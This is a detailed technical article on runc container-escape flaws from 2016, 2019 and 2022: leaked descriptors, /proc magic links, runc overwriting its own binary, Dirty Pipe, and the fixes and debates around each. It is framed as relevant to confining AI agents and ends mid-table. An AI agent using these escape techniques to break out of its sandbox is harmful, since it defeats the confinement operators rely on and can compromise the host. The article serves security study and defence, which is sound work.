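# Leaked file descriptors in container runtimes: how runc let containers reach the host, and what this means for agent sandboxes

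## How a container is started and what a file descriptor carries

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine: their own files, their own process list, and usually their own network. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, whereas a virtual machine boots its own. The machine and its main system are called the host. A low-level program called the runtime creates containers and starts processes in them. The most widely used runtime is runc, which is open source. Docker uses it, and so do many installations of Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Developers mostly use containers to package server software, but they also use them to confine AI agents, which are models that act by running commands and using tools, so that a bad command damages the container and not the host.

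This only works if code inside the container cannot access the host's files. Researchers have found several flaws in runc that let it do so. Three of them, CVE-2016-9962, CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626, are closely related. The maintainers have patched all three. None of them required a kernel bug. The process that becomes the container's program starts on the host, and in each case code in the container gained access to something that process had brought with it.

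### What separates a container from the host

Linux has no single "container" feature. A runtime assembles one from several kernel mechanisms:

- Namespaces give a group of processes its own instance of something that is otherwise global. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, part of the standard reference manual for Linux, has eight types. The mount namespace holds the set of mounted file systems that a process sees, and the PID namespace holds the process list. A user namespace maps user IDs, so that root inside can be an unprivileged user on the host.
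- The system call pivot_root (a system call is a request to the kernel) swaps the root of the file tree. The container's image, a directory tree with its programs and libraries, becomes "/", and the runtime can then unmount the host's old root.
- Capabilities split root's power into separate permissions. Docker leaves a container's root user so few of them that Dragon Sector, the security team whose members found the 2019 flaw, call it de facto an unprivileged user.
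- Seccomp filters system calls, blocking some outright and others depending on their arguments.
- Security modules such as SELinux enforce an administrator's policy through checks at many points in the kernel.

Control groups, or cgroups, add limits on memory and processor time.

The order of these steps matters. Dixon's *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* builds a small container program whose log shows a typical sequence: set the resource limits, pivot the root, unmount the old root, enter a user namespace, switch user, drop capabilities, filter system calls, and only then run the shell. Much of this order is fixed because the process has to do privileged work before it gives up its privileges. Calling pivot_root, for example, requires a powerful capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN. During setup, the process is therefore partly in the container but still has many of its privileges on the host.

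### A file descriptor is permission already granted

When a program opens a file by its path, the kernel checks permissions and returns a file descriptor, a small whole number that indexes the process's table of open files. The program then uses this number instead of the path to read and write. According to Linux man-pages' *open(2)*, the descriptor still refers to the same open file even if somebody later deletes the path or points it to a different file.

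Watson, Anderson and colleagues call descriptors "unforgeable tokens of authority" in *Capsicum*, which describes a sandboxing design for the FreeBSD operating system. A child process can inherit descriptors, and one process can pass them to another. Capsicum's "capabilities" are tokens of this sort and are unrelated to the Linux capabilities above. Under ambient authority, by contrast, a program names a file and the kernel decides whether to allow access based on which user is running the program. A mount namespace and a new root change what a path leads to, but they don't affect descriptors that the kernel has already issued.

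Suppose a process on the host opens the directory /srv/records and receives descriptor 7. It then enters a new mount namespace, makes a container's image its root and detaches the old root. The path /srv/records now refers to whatever the image has under that name, if anything. But some Linux calls, such as openat, can start a lookup from a directory descriptor instead of the root. If the process opens march.txt relative to descriptor 7, it gets the host's march.txt, which no ordinary path in the container can reach. If it then starts another program and descriptor 7 stays open, that program can do the same. A leaked descriptor is one that stays open in, or within reach of, a process that was not meant to have it.

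A descriptor for one host directory can give a program access to much of the host's file system, because an ordinary Linux lookup lets the program use ".." to climb out of that directory. In Capsicum's sandbox mode, the kernel refuses relative paths that contain "..", so a program with a descriptor for /lib cannot climb from there to /etc. Linux applies such a rule only if the program requests it, through the newer call described in Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. File permissions still apply, but they offer little protection without a user namespace, because root in the container then has the same user ID as root on the host.

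Long before containers, administrators confined services with chroot, a simpler call that changes only a process's root directory. Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)* warns that the call leaves the working directory unchanged and does not close open descriptors, which may give access to files outside the new tree. According to Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)*, the newer pivot_root call also changes the root and working directories of every process in the mount namespace, provided they point at the old root directory itself. It does not close or change open descriptors either.

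### References without a number, and the links that expose them

A process carries three more references of this kind that have no descriptor number. Its working directory is where relative paths start. Its root directory is where paths beginning with "/" start. Its executable is the file whose code it is running.

Linux makes all of them visible under /proc, a directory tree that the kernel generates to describe running processes. Each process has a subdirectory there named after its process ID, and /proc/self always leads to the subdirectory of the process that accesses it. The last column below concerns execve, the system call a process uses to replace the program it is running without becoming a new process.

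| Reference | Entry under /proc | What execve does to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open file or directory | /proc/PID/fd/N | Keeps it, unless it has the close-on-exec mark |
| Working directory | /proc/PID/cwd | Keeps it |
| Root directory | /proc/PID/root | Keeps it |
| Executable | /proc/PID/exe | Replaces it with the new program |

These entries look like symbolic links but are magic links, which refer directly to the kernel's own record of the open object, according to *symlink(7)* in the Linux man-pages. An ordinary symbolic link contains only a path, which the kernel looks up each time. Magic links work even for a file that has been deleted, and they can bypass the restrictions of a mount namespace, which is why attackers have used them in various exploits. A process's root link is also a magic link, and following it gives the same view of the file system as the process has, including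 its private mounts, according to ManKier's *proc_pid_root*. An administrator can use this to look into a container from the host. A process in the container can look into the host the same way if it can see a process whose root is still on the host.

A program that reads from descriptor 7 uses an existing opening, but if it opens the magic link /proc/self/fd/7, it creates a new one and the kernel checks the file's permissions again. In an example in Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fd(5)*, an unprivileged program can read from a pipe it inherited but gets "Permission denied" when it tries to open the same pipe through /proc. Root often passes this second check, and the new opening can have different rights from the old one, such as write access where the first allowed only reading.

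### Creating a container and joining one

runc has two main jobs. "runc run" creates a container and starts its first process. "runc exec" starts a further process in a container that is already running, and "docker exec" relies on it. In both cases the work inside the container falls to runc init, a stage of runc that enters the container, sets it up and then turns into the requested program.

Creating a container takes roughly seven steps:

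1. runc, on the host, reads the container's configuration and starts runc init.
2. runc places the new process in a control group.
3. runc init moves into new namespaces.
4. It mounts the container's file systems, including the image, /proc and any host directories that the operator wants to share.
5. It makes the image its root with pivot_root and detaches the old root.
6. It sets the working directory and takes on the configured user, capabilities, security-module profile and seccomp filter.
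7. It calls execve, and the requested program takes its place.

Joining one takes five, because the namespaces and mounts already exist:

1. runc, on the host, starts runc init.
2. runc init joins the container's namespaces.
3. It forks, that is, it creates a child process, and the child is a member of the container's PID namespace.
4. The child sets the working directory and takes on the user, capabilities, profile and filter.
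5. It calls execve.

Joining is the riskier of the two, because a process already in the container may be hostile. From step 3, the joining process appears in the container's process list. Until step 5, its executable is still runc, a file on the host, and it may still have descriptors that it opened or inherited there. Dragon Sector, who searched for this window, also count the process's root and working directory as host references until runc updates them.

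runc joins all the namespaces it needs before it forks, which prevented a broader attack the researchers had hoped for. If runc had entered the PID namespace first and the others later, a process in the container could have stopped the new process while it still had the host's mount namespace. The remaining weakness was that the new process, although in the right namespaces, still held some references it should not have had.

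### Close-on-exec and the dumpable flag

Linux has two settings that bear on these leftovers. One takes effect at execve and the other protects the process before it.

By default a descriptor stays open across execve, which is how a shell can connect a program to a file or pipe before starting it. If a descriptor is marked close-on-exec, the kernel closes it when execve succeeds, as Linux man-pages' *F_GETFD(2const)* specifies. A program can set this mark when it opens the file, with the option O_CLOEXEC, or add it later. Adding it later is risky in a program with several threads, because one thread may start a new program after another has opened a file but before it has marked the descriptor. The new program then inherits the descriptor by accident.

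The dumpable flag was originally meant to control whether the kernel may write a process's memory to disk after a crash, and it still does. It also affects whether other processes may inspect that process, either through ptrace, the system call that debuggers use to read and alter a running process, or through the magic links in /proc. Some programs turn the flag off to prevent such inspection. The Linux kernel documentation mentions ssh-agent, which holds a user's login keys in memory.

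Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* lists the full check in order. A process may always inspect itself. To inspect another process, it must have matching user and group IDs, and the target must be dumpable. The kernel then consults the security modules. The one that every kernel runs denies access if the two processes are in different user namespaces or if the target has capabilities that the inspector lacks. A process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace passes all of these checks, although a further module such as SELinux can still deny access.

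When a joining process runs as root in a container without its own user namespace, the container's root processes have the same IDs and pass the first test. The capability test stops them only while the joining process has more capabilities than they do, and it gives up those extra capabilities in step 4. After that, the dumpable flag is the main remaining protection against other processes in the container using its host references. When Dragon Sector examined runc in January 2019, runc kept the flag off for this process, and they could not use its root and working-directory links.

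At execve, the kernel closes the descriptors marked close-on-exec and the process becomes dumpable again, as Sarai (2024) points out in *runc*, the maintainers' advisory on the latest of the three flaws. This is safe as long as the process retains nothing from the host, but close-on-exec covers only descriptors. If runc init sets its working directory through a descriptor, it keeps that working directory after the descriptor closes. And since a process may always inspect itself, the dumpable flag does not stop runc init from following its own links under /proc/self if a path supplied by the container's image or configuration leads there.

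### Where the three vulnerabilities fall

- CVE-2016-9962, joining, between steps 3 and 5: the container's first process could use ptrace on the newcomer and reach its descriptors, according to OSV's *CVE-2016-9962* (2017).
- CVE-2019-5736, the execve that ends both procedures: the "requested program" could turn out to be runc's own executable, which code in the container could then overwrite on the host.
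- CVE-2024-21626, setting the working directory, step 6 of creating and step 4 of joining: a leaked descriptor allowed a working directory in the host's file system.

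## Joining a running container: the 2016 race, CVE-2016-9962

When runc creates a container, it also creates a state directory for it on the host. This directory holds a description of the container and, until the container's program starts, a named pipe. Once runc init has set up the container, it waits on this pipe for runc's instruction to start the program. By then runc init has a new root, so it can no longer reach the pipe by its host path. In 2016 runc therefore opened the state directory beforehand and let runc init inherit the descriptor.

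A process that joins a running container has nothing to wait for, so runc exec didn't need the state directory, but it passed the descriptor on anyway. The same function prepared runc init for both starting and joining a container, and it opened the directory before checking which it was doing. During a join, the code inside the container discarded the descriptor's number and relied on the close-on-exec flag to close the descriptor itself. The joining process therefore held an unused open descriptor for a host directory from the time it entered the container until execve.

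### What a process inside could do with it

A hostile process in the container cannot start a join itself, so it has to wait until somebody on the host runs docker exec and a new process appears in the container's process list. If the hostile process runs as root, it then has two ways to reach the descriptor.

One way is to use ptrace. Sarai (2016), in *libcontainer: init: only pass stateDirFd when creating a container*, describes a process in the container that attaches to the joining process and stops it from closing the descriptor, which gives the attacker unlimited time. The other way is to open the joining process's magic link under /proc/PID/fd. This needs no control over the joining process, but the attacker has to open the link before the descriptor is closed.

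Either way, the attacker gets the state directory, which contains little of interest but lies outside the container's root. A path lookup that starts there never reaches that root on the way up, so the attacker can use ".." to climb to the top of the host's file tree.

With ptrace, an attacker can do more than use a leaked descriptor. McCauley (2017), in Docker's security advisory *Docker 1.12.6*, also warns that the container's main process could modify runc's state before the joining process is fully inside. Red Hat's entry for the flaw mentions reading the joining process's memory and intercepting its system calls, which could amount to a complete escape.

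### From LXC to runc

The same mistake had been disclosed in another container system a few weeks earlier. LXC is an older set of tools for running containers on Linux, and its lxc-attach command does roughly what runc exec does. Roman Fiedler of the Austrian Institute of Technology discovered that a malicious root user in an LXC container could use ptrace on the lxc-attach process as it entered the container. Hicks (2016) made this public on 23 November 2016 in *Security issue in LXC (CVE-2016-8649) with additional Linux kernel implications*.

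In LXC, the descriptor was for the host's /proc directory. To put the incoming process under the right AppArmor or SELinux label, lxc-attach had to write to one file there. But a descriptor for the whole directory let an attacker reach the rest of the host's file system. The LXC developers fixed this by passing a descriptor for only that file.

Hicks also described a related problem that the LXC fix did not solve. An attacker who uses ptrace to control the process joining the container can stop it from taking on its security label or dropping its privileges. The kernel developer Eric Biederman had written a patch against this for containers with their own user namespace. Hicks considered the problem much less serious once the descriptor was gone, because without a reference to the host, a process that escapes its label has no obvious way to reach the host's files.

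Aleksa Sarai, who then worked on containers at SUSE, wrote a patch for the equivalent flaw in runc within days. The patch is dated 29 November 2016, and one copy lists LXC's CVE-2016-8649 as the flaw it fixes, presumably because runc's own number did not exist yet. A later copy in an openSUSE package lists CVE-2016-9962 instead. McCauley and Red Hat credit the discovery jointly to Sarai and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker. SecurityWeek's *Docker Patches Container Escape Vulnerability* credits Alexander Bergmann, apparently by mistake.

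### The repairs in runc

Sarai's first patch addressed the cause of the leak. It moved the line that opens the state directory to after the check for which job runc is doing, so that only a newly created container receives the descriptor and a joining process can't leak it. Sarai noted in the code that dealing with the descriptor once runc init was running in the container would be too late, since a racing process might already have opened it.

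The maintainers did not use this patch for the security release. According to a note SUSE added to it, they agreed that it was too complicated for a security fix and should go into runc after the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw keep it secret while they prepare updates. The patch changed only five files, but it altered how runc passes information to runc init. SUSE included it in its own packages on top of the official fix.

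The official fix was *Set init processes as non-dumpable*, by runc maintainer Michael Crosby (2016), dated 7 December. It let runc exec keep passing the descriptor but tried to stop other processes from reaching it. The patch turns off the dumpable flag before runc init joins any of the container's namespaces. When runc init appears in the process list, other processes in the container can then neither attach to it with ptrace nor follow its magic links. The kernel turns the flag back on at execve, so the requested program behaves as before and a developer can still debug it.

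Making the joining process non-dumpable protects more than the state directory. It covers the process's executable, working directory, root directory and memory, as well as all its descriptors. Sarai's patch alone would have left the executable exposed, because it is not a descriptor. That executable is runc's own binary on the host, which became the target of the 2019 flaw. The flag also applies outside runc exec, when an operator creates a new container that shares some namespaces with an existing one. In that case, runc joins the existing namespaces before it makes the new ones. Sarai (2017), in a reply on *procfs: change the owner of non-dumpable and writeable files*, explained to kernel developers that runc has to be non-dumpable during this stage too, and that the PID namespace matters most.

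The attack was still possible with the flag set, because for a brief moment during execve a process in the container could open the descriptor.

An attacker will probably miss such a short moment on any single attempt, but can try again at every join and loses nothing by failing. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 100 succeeds and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success then passes 50% at 69 joins and reaches about 95% at 300. An administrator who occasionally opens a shell in a container might take months to make that many joins, while a harness that joins the container for each of an agent's commands could do so in an afternoon.

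Crosby's patch therefore also makes runc init close the state-directory descriptor immediately before calling execve. The descriptor was already marked close-on-exec, so the kernel would have closed it anyway, but Crosby added the explicit close because of the order in which the kernel carried out the steps of execve.

Docker released the fix in version 1.12.6 on 10 January 2017. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists all runc versions before 1.0.0-rc3 as affected.

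Sarai had called the first patch incomplete as well. According to the patch's description, a proper fix would remove the need to pass directory descriptors at all. runc later made this change. In the more recent runc code that Google publishes for its container operating system, runc init gets a descriptor only for the named pipe, of a type that identifies a file without opening it for reading or writing. Because a pipe is not a directory, no path can start from it. The LXC developers had chosen the same remedy. runc exec doesn't pass even this descriptor. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version passed a directory descriptor that allowed an escape, so the developers leave the pipe out of joins as a precaution, although passing it would no longer do harm.

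### The order of events inside execve

To a program, execve looks like a single step. In the kernel it is a sequence, and in Linux 4.9, the current version at the time, the relevant part ran as follows:

1. The kernel discards the old program's memory.
2. It makes the process dumpable again, if the usual conditions hold.
3. It does some further housekeeping.
4. It closes the descriptors that have the close-on-exec mark.

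Between steps 2 and 4, other processes could inspect the joining process while the descriptors it was about to lose were still open. runc init had turned off the dumpable flag and marked its descriptor close-on-exec. Both settings worked as documented, but the dumpable setting stopped protecting the descriptor slightly before close-on-exec closed it. A process in the container that kept trying to open the joining process's links under /proc/PID/fd could succeed during this gap.

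Crosby reported the ordering problem, and Sarai (2016) wrote the kernel patch, *fs: exec: apply CLOEXEC before changing dumpable task flags*. Sarai notes that an attacker can use the gap without the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability, and that it particularly concerns container runtimes because they join PID namespaces while holding descriptors for the host's file system. The patch moves one function call so that the kernel closes the marked descriptors while the process is still non-dumpable.

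Kernel developer Oleg Nesterov reviewed Sarai's first version and suggested a tidier place for the call, and Sarai moved it there the next day. Biederman, another kernel developer, also commented, having assumed that an existing lock already prevented this kind of race. The kernel holds that lock during execve so that nobody can attach to a process halfway through. After checking again, Biederman saw that only the code for attaching with ptrace takes the lock, so a process can open a link under /proc without waiting for it.

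Al Viro, who maintains the kernel's file-system layer, signed off on the merged patch, and Sarai marked it for backporting to kernels as old as version 3.2. The patch closed the gap for every program that relied on both settings. runc still could not rely on the patch, because operators run it on many kernels, some of them years old. Closing the descriptor explicitly works on all of them.

The timing of the disclosure was a little odd, because Sarai posted the kernel patch to a public mailing list on 20 December 2016, three weeks before Docker's advisory. The message didn't name runc, but it also went to the runc developers' list and described container runtimes that join a PID namespace while holding host descriptors. With the LXC flaw also public, a careful reader could probably have worked out the runc flaw.

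### Whether the attack needed CAP_SYS_PTRACE

People disagreed from the start about how serious the flaw was. Docker called it a "minor" container escape, according to The Register's *Docker swings door shut on privilege escalation bug* (2017). SUSE's *Security update for containerd, docker, runc* (2017) rates it moderate and describes the race as difficult to exploit, while Arch Linux's *CVE-2016-9962 log* rates it high.

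The numerical scores differ too. On the 0-to-10 CVSS scale, the US National Vulnerability Database gives the flaw 6.4 and Red Hat now gives it 7.5. They differ only on scope, which records whether an attacker can affect anything beyond the flawed component. Red Hat holds that the attacker can, which seems right for an escape from a container to its host. The LXC flaw scores 9.1 in Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-8649* (2016), mainly because the scorers treated it as easy to exploit and reachable over a network. The two flaws work so similarly that the difference between 6.4 and 9.1 probably reflects the scorers' assumptions more than the flaws themselves.

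The main technical disagreement was over whether the attack required CAP_SYS_PTRACE, a capability Docker does not give to containers by default. If it did, most containers were safe without a patch.

Red Hat at first concluded that the flaw only mattered for containers that already had elevated privileges. Prpič (2017), in *CVE-2016-9962 docker*, opened the company's record of the flaw on 2 January, and Trevor Jay of its product security team added this assessment a day later. Jay had looked at two of Red Hat's Docker builds, 1.10.3 and 1.12.5. Both withheld CAP_SYS_PTRACE by default, and the older one also blocked the ptrace system call through its seccomp filter. After Docker's advisory came out, Jay (2017), in *Re: Docker 1.12.6 - Security Advisory*, told users that they could prevent such attacks completely, kernel bugs aside, by never running privileged containers or granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

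This was a check of default settings. Jay does not describe trying the attack on a container without the capability. Red Hat's *selinux mitigates container vulnerability* describes an experiment that Red Hat ran, but it tested SELinux. A process with a container's label received an open descriptor for an administrator's file, and SELinux blocked the process from writing to it.

By contrast, Sagie Dulce of the security company Aqua told SecurityWeek that the attack works in containers without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, although it is much easier with it. Dulce had tested this with a modified runc that paused before execve. The pause makes the race trivial to win, so the test doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against an ordinary runc. It does show that the kernel permits the access, which was the point in dispute. Two weeks before Jay's assessment, Sarai had written in a kernel patch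 that the same was true of the gap inside execve.

The kernel's rules for inspecting another process partly support both sides. Until the joining process gives up its extra capabilities, an attacker without CAP_SYS_PTRACE can't inspect it, and Jay's conclusion holds. After that, only turning off the dumpable flag could have stopped the container's root processes from inspecting it, and the unpatched runc left the flag on. An attacker without CAP_SYS_PTRACE therefore still has a window, but a shorter one.

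Red Hat changed its position on 22 June 2020, three and a half years later. Jason Shepherd raised the impact from Moderate to Important in the bug record, explaining that the attack does not require CAP_SYS_PTRACE "as previously thought". Shepherd mentions no new experiment.

Jay had also suggested that users who could not patch should block the ptrace system call with seccomp, but this gives only partial protection. It stops an attacker from attaching to the joining process, but not from opening a link under /proc/PID/fd, which is an ordinary file operation that a ptrace filter does not affect. The dumpable flag does not stop a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE, so Crosby's change offers little protection in containers to which an operator has granted that capability, as some do for debugging. In those containers, protection depends on whether the joining process holds anything from the host.

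## Starting the program: the overwritten runtime binary of 2019, CVE-2019-5736

After the 2016 fix, other processes in the container could not reach the joining process's executable, the host's runc binary, until execve made the process dumpable again. The container's own files determine which program execve starts, and what happens next depends on that program. In January 2019, Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski of Dragon Sector used this to overwrite runc on the host.

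### From a competition task to docker exec

The two had just come from 35C3, the Chaos Communication Congress of December 2018, where one task in the hacking competition, called "namespaces", involved a sandbox that outside processes could join. Solving it taught Dragon Sector how hard it is to make joining safe. On the way home they found out that docker exec works in a similar way, and they decided to try to reach the host from a container with Docker's default settings or stricter ones.

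Most of their ideas failed. They looked for leaked descriptors, as in 2016, but found nothing useful, because runc's processes communicated through local sockets, which nobody can reopen through /proc. They also considered creating a new user namespace inside the container, where they would hold every capability, and waiting for docker exec to join them there. But Docker's default settings block the system calls this requires, and the dumpable flag protected the joining process's executable link.

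Dragon Sector saw more promise in the directory /proc/PID/map_files, which has a magic link for every file a process has mapped into memory. Before execve, these links lead to files on the host, including the dynamic loader, which loads shared libraries for other programs. The team hoped to make docker exec run the host's loader inside the container and then overwrite it. But the kernel lets a process follow these links, even its own, only if it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

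An attacker could still make the joining process run a host file through one of its own links, and the link to the executable has no such requirement. Dragon Sector had a working attack on 1 January 2019 and reported it to Docker the same day.

### How a container could make runc run itself

When runc init calls execve, its root directory is already the container's, so the kernel looks for the requested program among the container's files. Whoever controls those files can make the program's path lead to /proc/self/exe. For runc init, this magic link refers to the runc binary on the host, and the dumpable flag doesn't stop a process from following its own links. The kernel then runs runc again instead of the container's program.

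Normally execve replaces the reference to runc, but here the new program is runc again. This second runc is dumpable and has no extra capabilities left, so a root process in the container can open the link to its executable (Unit 42, 2019).

The attacker still needs write access to the runc file. The kernel does not allow a program file to be opened for writing while a process is running it, and once the second runc exits, its entry under /proc disappears, along with the link. However, the attacker can open the file for reading while runc is running, keep that descriptor until runc has stopped, and then reopen the file for writing through the descriptor's own magic link. Root owns the runc file, so the new permission check succeeds unless the container has its own user namespace.

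The next time anyone uses runc on the host, the altered program runs as root, before it has entered a namespace or dropped a capability. This can happen very soon, because Docker calls runc once to start a container and again to delete it. Unit 42 could therefore compromise a host by having it run a malicious image once.

In the maintainers' advisory, *CVE-2019-5736*, Sarai (2019) writes that the attack works when somebody creates a container from the attacker's image or uses `docker exec` on a container the attacker could already write to. In both cases, the command has to run as root in the container, but the attacker doesn't have to choose it. Correctly configured user namespaces and some SELinux policies block the attack.

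The advisory gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.2, which assumes that the attacker can alter and disable things on the host but not read confidential data. That is hard to reconcile with the attacker's ability to run code as root. Rating the confidentiality impact as high would raise the score only to 7.5.

Other runtimes had the same problem. Sarai found that LXC was vulnerable to a more complicated version of the attack, which according to Unit 42 affected only privileged containers. Apache Mesos developers reported that their runtime was vulnerable too. systemd-nspawn apparently was not, because it attaches to containers differently. The runc maintainers had given vendors exploit code to test their patches and planned to publish it a week after the advisory. Other people published their own exploits within days, so the maintainers released theirs early, on 13 February.

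### Whether this was a leak

The kernel automatically provides a link to a process's executable. In 2019, runc had no descriptor to close until the attacker opened that link. In the 2016 case, by contrast, runc had left a descriptor open by mistake and could simply stop passing it on.

This had the same result as a leaked descriptor, although strictly speaking it wasn't one. A process in the container ended up with a reference to a host file that it was never meant to have. runc couldn't fix this by closing a descriptor, because the reference was to its executable, which a process needs in order to run. Instead, runc had to check what it was about to start, or make sure that its executable was a file the attacker could not usefully overwrite.

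### Two fixes that would not have worked

The maintainers and Dragon Sector discussed possible fixes from 3 to 5 January and rejected two of them.

The first was a check just before execve. runc would open the requested program and compare it with its own executable, using the numbers that identify files in a file system. If they matched, runc would stop. Otherwise it would start the program through the descriptor it had checked, so that nobody could swap the file between the check and the start.

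This would catch a link that leads directly to runc, but the file passed to execve is not always the file that runs. A script names an interpreter for the kernel to start, and many compiled programs name a dynamic loader in a similar way. The attacker could provide a file that passed the check because it was not runc, but that named /proc/self/exe as its interpreter or loader, so the kernel would open runc after the check had finished.

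A more general defence that Sarai was working on failed for the same reason. In February 2019 Sarai had kernel patches that would let a program refuse magic links when looking up a path, and these became the openat2 call in Linux 5.6. But as Sarai explained in 2024, obtaining a descriptor safely with openat2 doesn't make execve safe, because the kernel's loading code then opens further files that the caller can't control. Sarai thought that execveat, the version of execve that accepts a descriptor, might need restrictions of its own.

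The second rejected fix was to launch processes in the container with a static binary, which contains all the library code it needs. When runc started again inside the container, it loaded shared libraries from the container's file tree, so an attacker could supply a hostile library and have its code run within runc itself.

But the attacker didn't need hostile libraries, because execve had made the second runc dumpable, so any other root process in the container could open its executable link. The process had to act quickly, since the second runc had received no useful arguments and would soon exit. Dragon Sector found the window wide enough that their exploit for this case succeeded every time. A static binary would have protected only against a malicious image, because a new container starts with a single process and has no second one to watch for runc.

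### Running from a sealed copy

The fix that the maintainers adopted leaves the attacker free to make runc run itself, but changes which file runc is running. Sarai's patch, dated 9 January, works as follows:

1. runc creates a memfd, a file that exists only in memory and has no path.
2. It copies its own binary into this file.
3. It seals the file. Seals are restrictions that the kernel enforces on a memfd, and here they forbid writing to it, changing its size, and altering the seals themselves.
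4. It starts again from the copy, before it enters any of the container's namespaces.

From then on, /proc/self/exe leads to the copy. An attacker can still open that link, but can't write to the copy because it is sealed. Even if the seals failed, the attacker could change only the temporary copy, not the host's runc.

The copy also closes the gap that the 2016 fix left for processes with CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Unit 42 notes that a privileged container with AppArmor disabled could overwrite runc directly through the joining process's executable link, without first making runc execute itself. After the 2019 patch, that link points to the copy.

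Sarai saw from the beginning that the main drawback of copying the binary was memory use. Linux keeps recently read file contents in memory, in the page cache, and all processes running the same file share those pages, but each private copy needs its own. In the message with the original patch, Sarai (2019) suggested overlayfs, a file system that combines several directories into one view, as a possible later replacement that would keep the pages shared. Copying was much simpler, and the maintainers needed a fix quickly. runc adopted the overlayfs idea more than five years later.

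### Objections to the copy

Florian Weimer of Red Hat questioned the design the day after the advisory came out. Weimer found it odd for a security update to depend on a system call that runc had not needed before, and doubted that sealing was necessary. Weimer also thought that Linux's ability to execute a memfd looked like a kernel bug, and that nobody could now fix it because runc would rely on it.

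Sarai replied that runc can verify that a file is a memfd and is sealed. With other kinds of temporary file, an unusual configuration might leave runc assuming that it was safe when it was not. Sarai also disagreed that executing a memfd was a bug. Linux doesn't run files that somebody has open for writing, and executing a sealed memfd doesn't break that rule because nobody can open it for writing.

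Weimer had also seen a version of the patch that used the O_TMPFILE option, which creates an unnamed temporary file. A process can name such a file later, so Weimer saw no real gain in security. Sarai couldn't see how an attacker would benefit from that, since a process on the host would have to find the file and name it. Sarai disliked O_TMPFILE because runc can't distinguish such a file from an ordinary deleted one. It was still better than nothing on systems without memfd.

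Weimer's last and simplest suggestion was for runc to make an ordinary copy of itself that belongs to a different user, and ignore what happens to that copy. This fails for rootless containers, which an unprivileged user runs without help from root, because such a user can't transfer ownership of files to another user. Sarai also doubted that it would help for other containers, since the kernel also treats root in the container as root.

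Sarai made the stronger case on most points in this exchange, but Weimer was right that the new system call was a practical problem. The version that the maintainers merged (Sarai 2019, in *nsenter*) uses a memfd where possible and otherwise falls back to O_TMPFILE, and runc still has that fallback.

Steve Grubb, also of Red Hat, thought the patch looked like a workaround and not a fix for the root cause. Sarai disagreed, because the copy also protects against several other attacks, but added that the kernel patches would be an even better fix. In 2023 Sarai called blocking the attack in the kernel the long-term solution. That view supports Grubb's objection, because the copy makes the kernel's behaviour harmless only to runc, and any other program that enters a container has to protect itself.

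### Memory limits and the read-only mount

The copy takes about 10 MB of memory for every process that runc starts in a container, usually for only a few hundred milliseconds. Even so, if a container had a memory limit of around 10 MB, the kernel could kill its processes when runc joined it. Unit 42 attributed this to runc init making the copy after it had come under the container's limit. An automated Kubernetes test with a very small memory limit began to fail.

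The maintainers responded by replacing the copy with a read-only bind mount wherever runc had the privileges to create one. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory available at a second path. runc mounted its own binary at a temporary path, made that mount read-only, opened the file through it, detached the mount, and ran from the resulting descriptor. If an attacker tried to reopen the executable for writing, the kernel blocked the attempt because the mount was read-only, regardless of which user made it. Because runc no longer copied its binary, all these containers shared the same pages in memory. Only rootless containers, which could not use the mount, kept the sealed copy.

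The read-only mount was weaker than the original fix, although the difference did not matter until 2022. The mount prevents a process from opening the file for writing, but the file is still the host's runc binary.

### Dirty Pipe

Dirty Pipe, CVE-2022-0847, was a Linux kernel bug that let a process change the cached contents of a file it was only allowed to read. The process didn't have to open the file for writing, so a read-only mount didn't prevent this. The bind mount and the host's path referred to the same file and so shared the same pages in memory. A container that made runc run itself, as in 2019, could again get a readable reference to the binary and use the bug to change what the host would run next.

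Researchers at Datadog built a demonstration of this escape. It failed when they modified runc to copy its binary instead of mounting it, because the sealed copy has its own pages and the attacker could have changed only those. The maintainers had given up this protection to satisfy a test with an unrealistic memory limit.

The stable releases nevertheless kept the bind mount for another two and a half years, then dropped it mainly because it hurt performance. Sarai (2023), in *bsc1214960*, the change that removes it, explains that on machines that start very many containers, creating a mount each time made processes queue for a kernel lock until some containers failed to start. Systemd added to the load because it tracks every new mount on the host. Sarai also thought that the original complaint no longer mattered much, because few real containers are unable to spare 10 MB for so short a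 time, and newer systems charge the copy's memory to the host instead of the container.

The removal reached users in runc 1.1.15, in October 2024. By then Sarai had added a security reason for it, which was that a container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN could remove the mount's read-only setting and gain write access without a kernel bug.

### Three attempts to make protection cheap

Going back to the copy also brought back its cost, so the developers looked for something lighter. The 1.2 series introduced three methods.

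The first, runc-dmz, was a program of about 8 KB. runc init started a copy of runc-dmz, which then started the container's program. If the container tried the 2019 attack at that point, it reached the copy of runc-dmz instead of runc, so runc had to copy only the small program.

But the extra execve caused problems. runc sets the container's SELinux label to take effect at the next execve, which now started runc-dmz. kolyshkin reported in *runc-dmz does not play well with selinux* that the container's label did not give enough permission to run it. The extra execve could also change which capabilities the container's program received. The developers made runc-dmz optional before the final release of 1.2.0 and removed it ten days after that release, in 1.2.1.

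The second method, memfd-bind, was a background program that administrators could run on the host. It made one sealed 10 MB copy of runc and mounted it over the normal runc binary, so that all containers shared it. According to runc's *memfd-bind* documentation, the program had to keep running indefinitely. If somebody killed it, runc could not start until an administrator cleaned up the mount. Only root could execute the shared copy, and administrators had to stop the program before updating runc. The documentation also describes this method as slightly less secure against kernel bugs like Dirty Pipe, presumably because all containers share one copy.

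The third method was the overlayfs idea from 2019. Sarai, whose GitHub name is cyphar, proposed it in *dmz* (2024), a week before the release of 1.2.0. An overlayfs usually has a writable layer on top, so containers can share an image and still change files. runc builds one with only read-only layers, including the directory containing its binary, and runs the binary from there. Since there is no writable layer, a container can't make the file writable by changing a mount setting. runc also never attaches this mount to the host's file tree, so systemd doesn't detect it.

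Sarai compared the speed of all the methods on one laptop. The test repeatedly ran a command that does nothing in an existing container, and the times below are averages of five runs:

| Protection | Time per command | Extra memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.21 ms | None |
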